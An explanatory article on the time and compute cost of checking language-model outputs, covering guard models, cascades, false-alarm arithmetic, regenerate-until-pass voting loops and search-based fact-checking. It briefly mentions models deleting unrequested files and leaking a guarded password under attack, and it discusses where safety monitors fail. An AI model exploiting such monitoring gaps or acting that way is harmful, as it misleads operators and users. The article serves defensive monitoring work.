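# The latency and compute cost of checking language model outputs, and which safety checks can run in real time

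## What a check on a model's output costs in time and computing

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting each piece from the text before it. Such models now answer customers' questions, write software and operate other programs. They sometimes state falsehoods, comply with requests they should refuse, or delete files nobody asked them to delete, so companies that deploy them add checks.

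A check is any procedure for assessing whether a model's input, output or action is safe or correct. Many checks use a guard model, a separate model trained or prompted to classify content or actions as acceptable or not. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. Other checks search the web for evidence that supports an answer's claims, or ask the model the same question several times and compare the results.

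Each model call or retrieval request inside a check counts as one pass. Every pass takes time and occupies hardware that could otherwise serve another user. An operator can run a check on every message if it needs little time and computing. A more demanding check usually runs only after a lighter one flags something suspicious, or after the user already has the answer.

### Reading is fast and writing is slow

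Language models handle text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model first processes all its input tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decoding, it writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

A model reads its prompt (prefill) much faster per token than it writes its output (decoding). *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard that runs while a model is writing, includes timings of the model with the safeguard off. After a 1,000-token prompt, the first token took 104 milliseconds to appear and each further token took about 19. Reading a token therefore took around a tenth of a millisecond, and writing one took about 180 times as long. Decoding is slower because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token, whereas during prefill it applies the weights it fetches to many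 tokens together. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the chip's arithmetic units sit idle during the fetches in decoding.

Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for customers of its Azure cloud, puts the total in one line:

total time = time to first token + (time per token × tokens written)

For a 512-token answer to that 1,000-token prompt, the formula gives about 9.65 seconds, which matches the measured time. Decoding accounts for 99% of it. The length of a check's verdict therefore affects its latency far more than the length of the text it checks. A guard model that outputs one token spends nearly all its time on prefill. If it first writes out its reasoning, it generates every token of that reasoning at the slower decoding speed.

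The KV cache avoids much of the remaining input processing. It stores intermediate results so that a model doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text for each new token in an answer. Servers can also keep the cache between requests, so that requests that begin with the same text share the work. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes repeating this initial processing, called prefill, as the "largest avoidable cost" when many requests have a common beginning. This applies well to guard models because the same policy text precedes every message they judge. The requests must match from the first token, so the policy has to come before the new message.

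Caches can take up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 320 KiB of cache per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens. A cache is also valid only for the model that computed it, so a separate guard model has to process the conversation itself. A probe avoids this second pass because it uses activations the main model has already computed.

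Uber applies these savings in production. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that judges every request to the company's customer-facing agents and every final response from them. It outputs one token, allow or block. Fixed instructions and policy make up about 93% of its input, so the server takes them from the cache. The model has 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion for each token. The median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds on a single accelerator, excluding network and application time. To achieve this speed, the guardrail leaves the steps an agent takes between request and response unchecked and rejects the 2.1% of production prompts that exceed its length cap.

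### Latency, throughput and price

Latency is the time a user or program waits for a result. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given period, and price is what the operator pays for it. The three can change independently. A check that runs overnight on yesterday's conversations adds no latency, but it uses throughput and money. Operators can also pay for lower latency. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as quick at double the normal price. Scheduling sometimes adds latency by accident. Short calls, such as one-token guard calls, can end up waiting behind long ones when they share a deployment, so Microsoft recommends separate deployments.

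*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the cost of a check that calls a model as tokens read times the input rate, plus tokens written times the output rate. If the operator averages several verdicts on the same text, the output cost grows in proportion to the number of verdicts. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. In November 2026, OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Astra were $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Prices for the small GPT-6 Luna were a hundredth of these.

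We can use those rates to estimate what a check would cost. Suppose Astra writes a million answers of 500 tokens each, at a cost of $25,000 for the output tokens, and a guard model reads each answer along with 1,500 tokens of cached policy.

| Guard model | One-token verdict | 200-token reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | about $66 (0.3% of the output cost) | $165 (0.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | $6,550 (26%) | $16,500 (66%) |

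The percentages are a rough proxy for compute overhead, the computing a check uses as a share of what the main model uses. Reasoning multiplies the price of a check by two and a half, while the choice of guard model can multiply it by a hundred. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, not counting the tokens that the results add to the prompt, so one search costs as much as 150 of the cheapest checks in the table.

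In a conversation of 100 messages with 200 tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once reads 20,000 tokens. If it rereads the whole history at every message, it reads just over a million, because the total grows with the square of the number of messages. Caching reduces the computation for each reread token, but the growth is still quadratic.

### Several passes at once

Many checks need more than one pass. If each pass depends on the result of the previous one, their times add up, so ten passes of 0.2 seconds take 2 seconds. Independent passes can run in parallel, so the check takes only as long as the slowest pass but uses the same amount of computing.

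A check that runs several passes in parallel has to wait for the slowest, so it is more likely to be delayed than a single pass. Engineers measure tail latency, the latency of the slowest requests, with figures such as p99, the time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. In Uber's tests p99 was 77 milliseconds at 5 requests a second and 104 at 50, about four times the median, and queueing under heavier load raises it further. A single pass has a 1% chance of exceeding p99. With ten parallel passes, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) applies the same calculation to a request that needs replies from 100 servers. If each server takes over a second 1% of the time, 63% of requests take over a second.

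These figures assume that delays in one pass are independent of delays in the others. Passes on one overloaded machine tend to be slow together, which makes delays less frequent than the formula predicts but harder to avoid. When the slowness is local, sending a second copy of a late request helps. In a Google benchmark that Dean and Barroso report, sending a duplicate after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile read time from 1,800 milliseconds to 74, with 2% more requests. A check built from many small lookups could use this method with little extra computing, but duplicating long model calls would take more.

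### Why blocking undoes streaming

A blocking check must finish before the output appears or the action runs. An after-the-fact check runs once the user has the output or the action has happened. The difference is largest in chat, where interfaces stream text to the screen as the model writes it. Streaming lets people start reading early but doesn't make the answer finish any sooner.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes a 500-token answer at 100 tokens a second, and the interface shows it in 50-token pieces. The first text appears 0.5 seconds after the model starts writing, and the answer is complete after 5 seconds. A guard model takes 0.2 seconds to read the whole answer and give a one-token verdict. Writing a 200-token reasoned verdict at the same speed as the answer adds 2 seconds.

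| Arrangement | First text visible | Verdict ready |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.5 s | none |
| After-the-fact check, one-token verdict | 0.5 s | 5.2 s |
| Blocking check, one-token verdict | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Blocking check, 200-token reasoned verdict | 7.2 s | 7.2 s |

The one-token blocking check delays the first text by 4.7 seconds, but the guard model runs for only 0.2 seconds of that. For the other 4.5 seconds, the system holds back text while the language model writes the rest. A faster guard model would therefore shorten the delay by at most 0.2 seconds. To shorten it further, the operator has to check the output in smaller pieces or release text before it has been checked.

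Cloud providers offer both options. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, a guide to Amazon's Bedrock service, describes a default mode that scans each chunk of text before sending it to the user. The other mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so users may see some inappropriate text before the service blocks the rest. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information.

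Checking each chunk of an answer while the model writes the next one reduces the delay from repeated checks. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with a guard model that took 36 milliseconds per call. Pausing the writing for a check after every chunk added 576 milliseconds in total. Overlapping the checks with the writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because each chunk took longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens a second, the guard model fell behind and the added delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds. A single check of the complete answer also delayed the end of the answer by 36 milliseconds, but if that check blocks the output, the user sees nothing until it finishes. Overlapping still takes 16 guard calls instead of one, so it uses more computing.

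### How long people will wait

Whether five seconds of blank screen matters depends on how patient users are. By the old rules of thumb in interface design, a response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within 1 second preserves the flow of thought, and attention wanders at 10 seconds. Newer evidence suggests that people are more patient than that when chatting with language models.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chat assistant whose first token arrived after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not significantly change how many prompts people sent or how often they copied the output. About a quarter of people noticed a delay at 2 seconds, and about four fifths did at 20. People rated the answers less thoughtful at 2 seconds (5.76 on a seven-point scale)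 than at 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and many who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the assistant was deliberating.

On this evidence, the illustration's 5.2 and 7.2 seconds are well within what chat users tolerate. But the participants were paid to finish the tasks and could not switch to a faster product, and users who are free to leave may be less tolerant. The experiment also had no delay under 2 seconds, so it did not measure the effect of slowing an instant reply. *Wait for It* (2026) cites work by Arapakis and colleagues finding that tolerance in mobile web search falls sharply once delays pass 7 to 10 seconds.

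Spoken conversation leaves much less time for checks. The same paper gives the average gap between turns in spoken English as about 239 milliseconds, roughly the time of ten Uber guard calls in a row. People tolerate longer gaps from machines. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), participants in virtual reality talked with characters that replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds, and the experience deteriorated beyond 4 seconds. A thinking gesture with a spoken "hmm, let's see" made the wait seem shorter, but a loading icon with a sound did not significantly help. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, counts a reply as late if it takes 2.75 seconds or more, or 4 seconds or more if the agent had to call a tool.

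A safety check can use only part of that time. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), which describes a deployed voice agent for patients, treats the delay before the agent starts speaking as a budget shared by detecting that the patient has finished, transcribing the words, running the language model and synthesizing the voice. A reasoned verdict that takes two seconds would use most of the time *EVA-Bench* allows for an ordinary turn.

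### Cascades and the arithmetic of rare harm

Most traffic is harmless, so an operator can save a great deal by examining most of it lightly. A cascade is a sequence of checks in which a cheap one screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. The idea predates language models: *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to Viola and Jones, who in 2001 sped up object detection in images by discarding most candidates with a very cheap test. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per case, the expensive one c₂, and the escalation rate f is the share of traffic that moves on, the average cost is

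c₁ + f·c₂

Suppose a cascade runs a first check on every output, using 1 unit of computing, and a second check only on the outputs the first one flags, using 50 units. If the first check flags 2% of outputs, the average is 2 units per output, compared with 50 for running the second check on everything. If it flags 20%, the average rises to 11. Anthropic used a cascade to help reduce the extra computing for its jailbreak classifiers from about 24% to about 1%.

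A user whose message escalates waits for both stages, so once f exceeds 1%, the p99 latency is that of the slow path, even if the average is low. Anything the cheap stage misses never reaches the expensive one, which limits detection for the whole cascade. Adding more stages may not be worthwhile. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) found that cascades of more than two models gained little accuracy over well-tuned pairs on five benchmarks, though it tested question answering rather than screening for harm.

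Keeping f low depends mainly on the first stage's false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, and a check detects 90% of harmful cases with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million cases, 100 are harmful and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless cases, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. If harm were ten times as common, 47% of the same check's flags would be correct.

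*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about computer break-ins and concluded that false alarms limit a detector more than missed attacks do. Recent measurements support this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that ranked an attacked run above a harmless one 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of runs and a threshold set to catch four fifths of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 12% when the harmless runs were ordinary to 4% when all of them were hard cases. In its tests, SentGuard flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. If that rate held on traffic with one harmful answer in 10,000, only about one flag in 800 would be right. The real figure would probably be better, because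 benchmarks contain more borderline material than ordinary traffic does, but it would have to be vastly better before anyone could use the flags to block answers.

A false positive rate that would be too high for a check that refuses requests may be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade, where a wrongly flagged request only gets a second check and a short delay. Operators can also check less often. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating on high-value decisions, such as large bank transfers, where attacks make up more of the traffic and a false alarm may require only a call back to the customer.

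## Loops that regenerate an answer until it passes

When a check rejects an answer, the operator still has to send the user something. One remedy is to generate and check new answers until one passes. Each retry requires another full generation and another check, and the user has to wait for both.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper by Watts and Sokol from August 2026, describes a loop of this kind. A generator writes a draft. Then n checkers, all copies of one language model with the same prompt, each vote to approve or reject it without seeing the other votes. The copies can disagree because language models choose their words partly at random. If at least k of them approve, the system outputs the draft. Otherwise it discards the draft, and the generator writes a new one without any information about why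 the last one failed.

### What the loop costs and what gets through

Let p be the share of drafts that are bad, and let g and b be the chances that the checkers approve a good draft and a bad one. The chance that a round ends in approval is

A = (1 − p)g + pb

If every round approves its draft with the same probability A, the chance of needing more than m rounds is (1 − A)ᵐ. Summing this over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives an average of 1/A rounds. Each round takes one call to write the draft and n calls to check it, so the loop uses (1 + n)/A calls on average. A round produces and approves a bad draft with probability pb, so the bad share of approved outputs is pb/A.

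Suppose 5% of drafts are bad, and a checker approves 95% of good drafts (g = 0.95) and 20% of bad ones (b = 0.2). The probability that a draft is approved, A, is then 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.9125. If three independent checkers must all approve, g falls to 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 and b to 0.2³ = 0.008, so A falls to about 0.815. If at least k of n checkers must approve, g and b are the binomial probabilities of getting k or more approvals.

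| Rule | Average calls | Bad share of outputs | Rounds at p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| One checker | 2.19 | 1.1% | 2 |
| Two of three | 4.22 | 0.55% | 2 |
| Three of three | 4.91 | 0.05% | 3 |

Requiring all three checkers to pass an answer looks better than requiring two of three, at least by average number of calls, but it lengthens the slowest waits. If a draft takes 5 seconds to write and 0.2 seconds to check, going from one checker to three that must all pass the draft raises the average wait only from 5.7 seconds to 6.4, but raises the p99 wait from 10.4 seconds to 15.6.

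Calls also differ in how much compute they use. If a check takes r times as much compute as a draft, the loop uses as much compute as (1 + rn)/A drafts on average. In Watts and Sokol's two experiments r was 0.29 and 1.41, and checking used most of the compute. With a small guard model whose one-token verdict takes 0.3% as much compute as the answer, requiring three unanimous votes brings the total to only 1.24 times the compute of an unchecked answer. Nearly all of the extra compute goes to regeneration, and 73% of the rejected drafts are good. When checkers use this little compute, their false positive rate affects the total more than their number does.

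Watts and Sokol also suggest running the checkers one after another and stopping once the remaining votes can't change the result. In the example, this reduces the number of calls from 4.2 to 3.3 under the two-of-three rule, but only from 4.9 to 4.6 under the unanimous rule, because most drafts are good and need all three votes to pass. The checks then take up to three times as long, which matters mainly for reasoned verdicts.

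### Choosing n and k from a sample

To choose n and k, Watts and Sokol collect drafts for the application, label each one good or bad, and run 50 checks on every draft. They use the results to estimate p and how often a single checker approves good and bad drafts. A program then computes the cost and failure rate of each combination of n and k, and discards any combination that another one beats on both. The operator picks the lowest-cost remaining combination that meets the target failure rate.

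This method was tested on two tasks. In one, a user insists on a wrong answer to a math problem, and GPT-4o-mini ended up with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 drafts. In the other, a customer service bot has to keep a password secret, and an attack got GPT-3.5 Turbo to reveal it in 11 of 50.

The simpler of their two estimators assumes that all bad drafts are equally likely to fool the checkers. This is too optimistic, because some bad drafts fool the checkers far more often than others, and those are the ones that survive. The more careful estimator gives each sampled draft its own approval rate. The two estimates differ most at extreme targets. For one failure in a trillion on the password task, the simple estimator gives 41 times the compute of an unchecked answer, and the careful one gives about 160 times.

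In live runs with six checkers, wrong math answers fell from 62% to 15.6% of outputs, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The estimators had predicted 15.5% and 17.2%. Password leaks fell from 22% to 3.2%, against predictions of 2.2% and 4.2%. The paper gives the threshold as four votes of six, but its simple formula yields 15.5% and 2.2% only with a threshold of three. A threshold of four gives 3.7% and 0.35%, so the runs probably accepted drafts on three votes. If so, requiring a fourth vote would have cut failures at least fourfold by the same formula.

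The one-in-a-trillion figures deserve little trust. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as compute increases, if the response that checkers approve most often is safe. They concede that nobody can guarantee this when there are astronomically many possible responses. A sample of 100 drafts will almost certainly miss a bad response that turns up once in 10,000. If the checkers always approve that response, the loop fails at least once in 10,000 outputs, however many checkers vote.

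### Checkers that share their mistakes

The table above assumes that checkers err independently, which copies of one model don't. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models ten times each whether an answer was correct. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated verdicts on the same item had a correlation ρ between 0.50 and 0.93. The number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth is

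n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and it can never exceed 1/ρ. Ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

Their statistical model gives each item its own approval rate, spread around the average by an amount that depends on ρ. Putting the three unanimous checkers through it gives these results:

| Correlation between checkers | Average calls | Bad share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.91 | 0.05% |
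| 0.39 | 4.66 | 0.39% |
| 0.50 | 4.60 | 0.51% |
| 0.80 | 4.46 | 0.85% |
| 0.93 | 4.41 | 1.01% |

A single checker already brings the bad share down to 1.1% with 2.19 calls. At the lower end of the measured range, the two extra checkers halve the bad share rather than cutting it by a factor of more than 20. At the upper end, they double the number of calls and barely reduce the bad share.

Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39, the figure in the table, among nine models from seven developers, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on which people often disagree too, so some of these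 errors are debatable. But even on items where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Having the judges reason before voting made them slower and raised the correlation to 0.46.

Shared errors may become more common as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, and that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of math problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but no vote or cascade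 that picks one of the models' answers can get those 17 right. An operator with one model-based checker will probably gain more from adding a different kind of check, such as running the code or searching for evidence, than from adding two more copies of the same checker.

### More drafts or more checks

If extra checks add so little, the compute might be better used on extra drafts. For problems with a single right answer, a system can write several drafts and return the most common answer, without a checker. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, called majority voting, with one in which a model writes a verification of each draft and the system returns the draft with the best score.

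Earlier comparisons gave verification and majority voting the same number of drafts but left out the compute used for verifying, which made verification look about four times as efficient. With S drafts and V verifications of each, total compute is proportional to S(1 + λV), where λ is the length of a verification relative to a draft. In the main experiment λ was 2 and V was 32, so verifying a draft took 64 times as much compute as writing it. With verification, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed 8 times as much compute to match majority voting on competition math, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. The gains were larger on hard problems. Once the compute budget is big enough to make verification worthwhile, the best number of drafts grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of verifications per draft as the budget to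 the power 0.39. A budget ten times as large should therefore be spent on about 3.7 times as many drafts and 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

This doesn't transfer directly to safety checks. Majority voting needs answers that a program can count, which rules out a letter or a piece of advice. It also returns the most common answer even when that answer is bad, whereas Watts and Sokol's loop can still work when bad drafts outnumber good ones. A guard model that outputs one token makes λ very small, which removes most of the compute that counted against verification.

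Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found no fixed rule that works everywhere. With 64 drafts per question, using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised success by 4.8 percentage points on graduate-level science questions. On math problems, the same change moved success by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, because a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Extra votes lower the share of approved answers that are correct whenever they increase approvals of wrong answers by a larger factor than approvals of right ones.

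Iyengar instead proposes labeling a small pilot sample and calculating the split from it. This method came within 0.8 points of the best allocation chosen in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. A rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues lost 12 points on one math benchmark, though mostly because the adapted rule picked a model for which a single call exceeded a small budget.

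### Revising a rejected draft

Many systems don't throw the rejected draft away. They show it to the model and ask for a better version, which can repair a bad draft but can also spoil a good one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works out when this pays. If a revision fixes a share c of bad drafts and spoils a share γ of good ones, and a share q of drafts is good to begin with, revising helps only if

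c > γ × q / (1 − q)

When 95% of drafts are good, regeneration improves accuracy only if the chance of fixing a bad draft (c) is more than 19 times the chance of spoiling a good one (γ). Reitich cites an older result in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 math questions correctly, but only 183 after reviewing its own work.

Checking drafts first and revising only the rejected ones changes these odds. In the one-checker example, only 54% of rejected drafts are good, so c needs to be only 1.2 times γ for revision to help. A model that is usually right can therefore benefit from revising only flagged drafts, even though revising every draft would probably make its answers worse.

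Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if each round of revision fixes a constant fraction c of the wrong answers and spoils a constant fraction γ of the right ones, accuracy converges on c/(c + γ) wherever it started. The formula fit five rounds of self-correction by models of the GPT-4 generation well. A model that fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones ends up at about 91% accuracy, so if it started at 95%, each round would lower its accuracy.

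How much a retry improves an answer depends heavily on the feedback the model gets. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models five rounds on 1,000 difficult problems. When the proprietary reasoning models had to find their own mistakes, their scores changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When given a list of the requirements an answer had missed, most large models rose above 90%. That list came from the same checklist used to grade the answers, so an ordinary checker's feedback would help less, and newer models may be better at finding their own mistakes. Still, the gap is wide enough to complicate the case for one-token verdicts, which don't identify what needs fixing. An operator could run a one-token check on every draft and generate written reasons only after a rejection.

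Most of the gain usually comes from the early attempts. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026) reports success rates of about 62%, 70% and 75% after the first three attempts and 79% after the fifth. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), successive revisions of an agent's written instructions raised its score from 67.3% to 70.7% and then 76.6%, before lowering it to 75.3%. Coding agents in *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) gained most on the second attempt, and on the third some broke code that had worked. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on tests for existing features fell from 95% to 90%. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) defaults to one round of correction for similar reasons.

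There are exceptions. Revision raised average success from 54.6% to 78.0% in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), where the drafts were logic programs that a solver can run. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found that refinement kept correcting wrong answers over several rounds and made few right ones wrong. But *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that when models judged their own answers, they got worse at recognizing the correct ones still in the loop as it went on, as would be expected, since the answers a model easily recognizes as correct leave the loop early.

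### When to stop trying

The formulas for the loop assume that each retry has the same odds as the last, but a model fails on some prompts nearly every time. In Iyengar's example, a small Llama model solves an average math problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them, but the actual figure is 61%. Checkers' mistakes also repeat from draft to draft. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, so the eight checks provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

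In the extreme case, 5% of prompts always produce bad drafts and the rest never do, so the average p is still 5%. For those 5%, a loop without a cap runs until the check passes a bad draft, so 5% of its outputs are bad, the same as with no check. Requiring three independent checkers to all pass a draft doesn't lower that rate. It makes each of those prompts take 125 rounds and 500 calls on average before a bad draft passes.

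A cap on rounds turns many of these failures into requests that end without an approved answer. With one checker, the results are:

| Cap | No approved answer, equal odds | Bad share, equal odds | No approved answer, hopeless 5% | Bad share, hopeless 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 8.8% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| 2 rounds | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 3 rounds | 0.07% | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
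| None | 0 | 1.1% | 0 | 5% |

Real traffic lies somewhere between the two cases. In both, the second round recovers most of the good drafts that the checker wrongly rejected, and later rounds add few. If hard prompts are common, later rounds mainly give bad drafts more chances to pass. Capping the loop at two or three rounds therefore loses few good answers, and it limits the wait to at most 15.6 seconds for three rounds of 5.2 seconds each.

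The operator also has to decide what to do when a request reaches the cap or a check times out. Sending the last rejected draft reverses much of the loop's reduction in bad answers. With three unanimous checkers, equal odds and a cap of three rounds, it would raise the share of bad answers from 0.05% to 0.22%, even though only 0.6% of requests reach the cap. Refusing or handing the request to a person keeps that share low but fails some users who should have had an answer.

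The damage from rejecting correct answers depends on the application. On a benchmark of software repairs, Iyengar found that a check with no retry lowered the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct repairs without replacing them. That benchmark counts a missing repair as no better than a wrong one. When a wrong answer could do serious harm, a missing answer is usually much better, so even a single round with a strict check can be worth running.

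## Fact-checking an answer by searching and by resampling

A retry loop can only remove the errors its check detects. Factual errors are among the hardest to detect, because a language model writes an invented date as fluently as a real one. Researchers call such invented facts hallucinations and have developed two kinds of check for them. One searches the web for evidence on each claim in an answer. The other has the model answer the same question several times and measures how much the answers disagree. Early versions needed dozens or even hundreds of passes for a long answer, and most later work tries to get similar accuracy with fewer.

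### Questioning the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a way for a model to check its own draft without search. The model writes a draft, then a list of questions that test the draft's facts, then answers to those questions, and finally a corrected version. For example, if the draft gives the years of a war, one question is when the war started and ended.

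In the simplest variant of the method, the model writes the questions and their answers in a single pass with the draft in view. The whole procedure takes three passes, but the answers tend to repeat the draft's mistakes. The "factored" variant answers each question in a separate pass, without the draft in view. The most thorough variant adds one more pass per question to compare the new answer with the draft. With q questions, it takes 2q + 3 passes: the draft, the list of questions, q answers, q comparisons and the final version.

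The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. Its biographies contained 16.6 facts on average, and an automatic scorer found 55.9% of them supported. After checking with the most thorough variant, the biographies contained 12.3 facts, with 71.4% supported. Supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5. The three-pass variant raised the supported share to only 60.8%. The most thorough variant would need 37 passes to ask one question about each of 17 facts.

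Many of these passes can run in parallel. In the earlier example of a 500-token answer at 100 tokens a second, suppose the model writes 17 questions of 15 tokens each, and each answer and each comparison takes 20 tokens. If all the answers run at once, and then all the comparisons, the corrected version starts to appear after about 8 seconds and is complete after 13. Running the answers and comparisons one at a time would add 6.4 seconds. Most of the first 8 seconds goes to writing the draft and the questions, which parallel passes don't shorten.

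The method works because models often answer a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a long list. When asked to list people of a given profession born in a given city, Llama got only about 17% of the names right, but it answered about 70% of the follow-up questions on individual names correctly. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no ones, because models tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated.

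Questioning a model cannot add facts that it never learned. Perplexity AI, a commercial system that searches, still did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method can confirm wrong answers, especially in specialized fields where details keep changing.

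### Searching for every claim

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), which checks answers against search results. SAFE splits an answer into individual facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own, and decides whether it is relevant to the question. For each relevant fact, a model writes five search queries one at a time, using the earlier results to write the next. In a final call, the model judges whether the results support the fact.

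*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAFE makes up to 13 calls to check each relevant claim, 8 to a model and 5 to Google. In the paper's tests, SAFE made 106.9 searches per answer. At five searches per claim, that corresponds to about 21 claims and 171 model calls. Checking one long answer therefore takes roughly 278 calls in total, plus the model calls that split the answer into facts.

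The 21 claims don't depend on one another, so an operator can check them all at once. Within a claim, each query builds on the results of the previous one, so even with unlimited hardware the check takes 14 steps in sequence: splitting the answer, rewriting the fact, judging its relevance, five rounds of query and search, and the verdict. At half a second per step, they take 7 seconds. If delays are independent, the chance that at least one of the 278 passes exceeds its p99 latency is 94%.

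Measured times are longer. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) ran SAFE on 559 ready-made claims from three benchmarks. This took 4.25 hours with GPT-4o-mini and 4.62 hours with GPT-4o, or 27 to 30 seconds per claim. Each claim cost 0.6 cents to check with GPT-4o-mini and 1.7 cents with GPT-4o. Searches cost about a tenth of a cent each and made up 87% of the total cost with GPT-4o-mini.

An answer with 21 claims would therefore cost about 13 cents to check with GPT-4o-mini and 35 cents with GPT-4o. Writing a 500-token answer with GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 cents, so even the cheaper check costs about five times as much as the answer. At OpenAI's current rate of $10 per thousand searches, the searches alone would cost $1.07. Xie and colleagues describe SAFE as cost-effective compared with human annotation.

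On the three benchmarks, SAFE with GPT-4o caught 60% to 77% of the false claims and wrongly rejected 10% to 20% of the true ones. Some of these errors come from flaws in the benchmarks. Xie and colleagues examined 135 errors made by their own search-based checker and traced 44 to faulty labels, claims too vague or subjective to check, or entries that weren't claims.

### Getting by with fewer searches

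Running five searches for every claim is wasteful when the model already has the answer. Xie and colleagues built FIRE, a checker that lets the model choose at each step whether to give a verdict or search again. With GPT-4o-mini, it ran about one search for every three claims. Cost fell from 0.6 to 0.06 cents per claim, and time fell from 27 to 8 seconds.

Skipping searches makes FIRE miss more false claims when the facts are obscure. On the benchmark with the most rare knowledge, SAFE with GPT-4o-mini caught 79% of false claims, FIRE caught 59%, and FIRE with searching switched off caught 48%. On the other two benchmarks, FIRE came within two percentage points of SAFE. On a fourth benchmark, forcing FIRE to search at least once per claim raised the share of false claims it caught from 74% to 78%, but it also made the model reject more true claims and nearly doubled the cost of searching.

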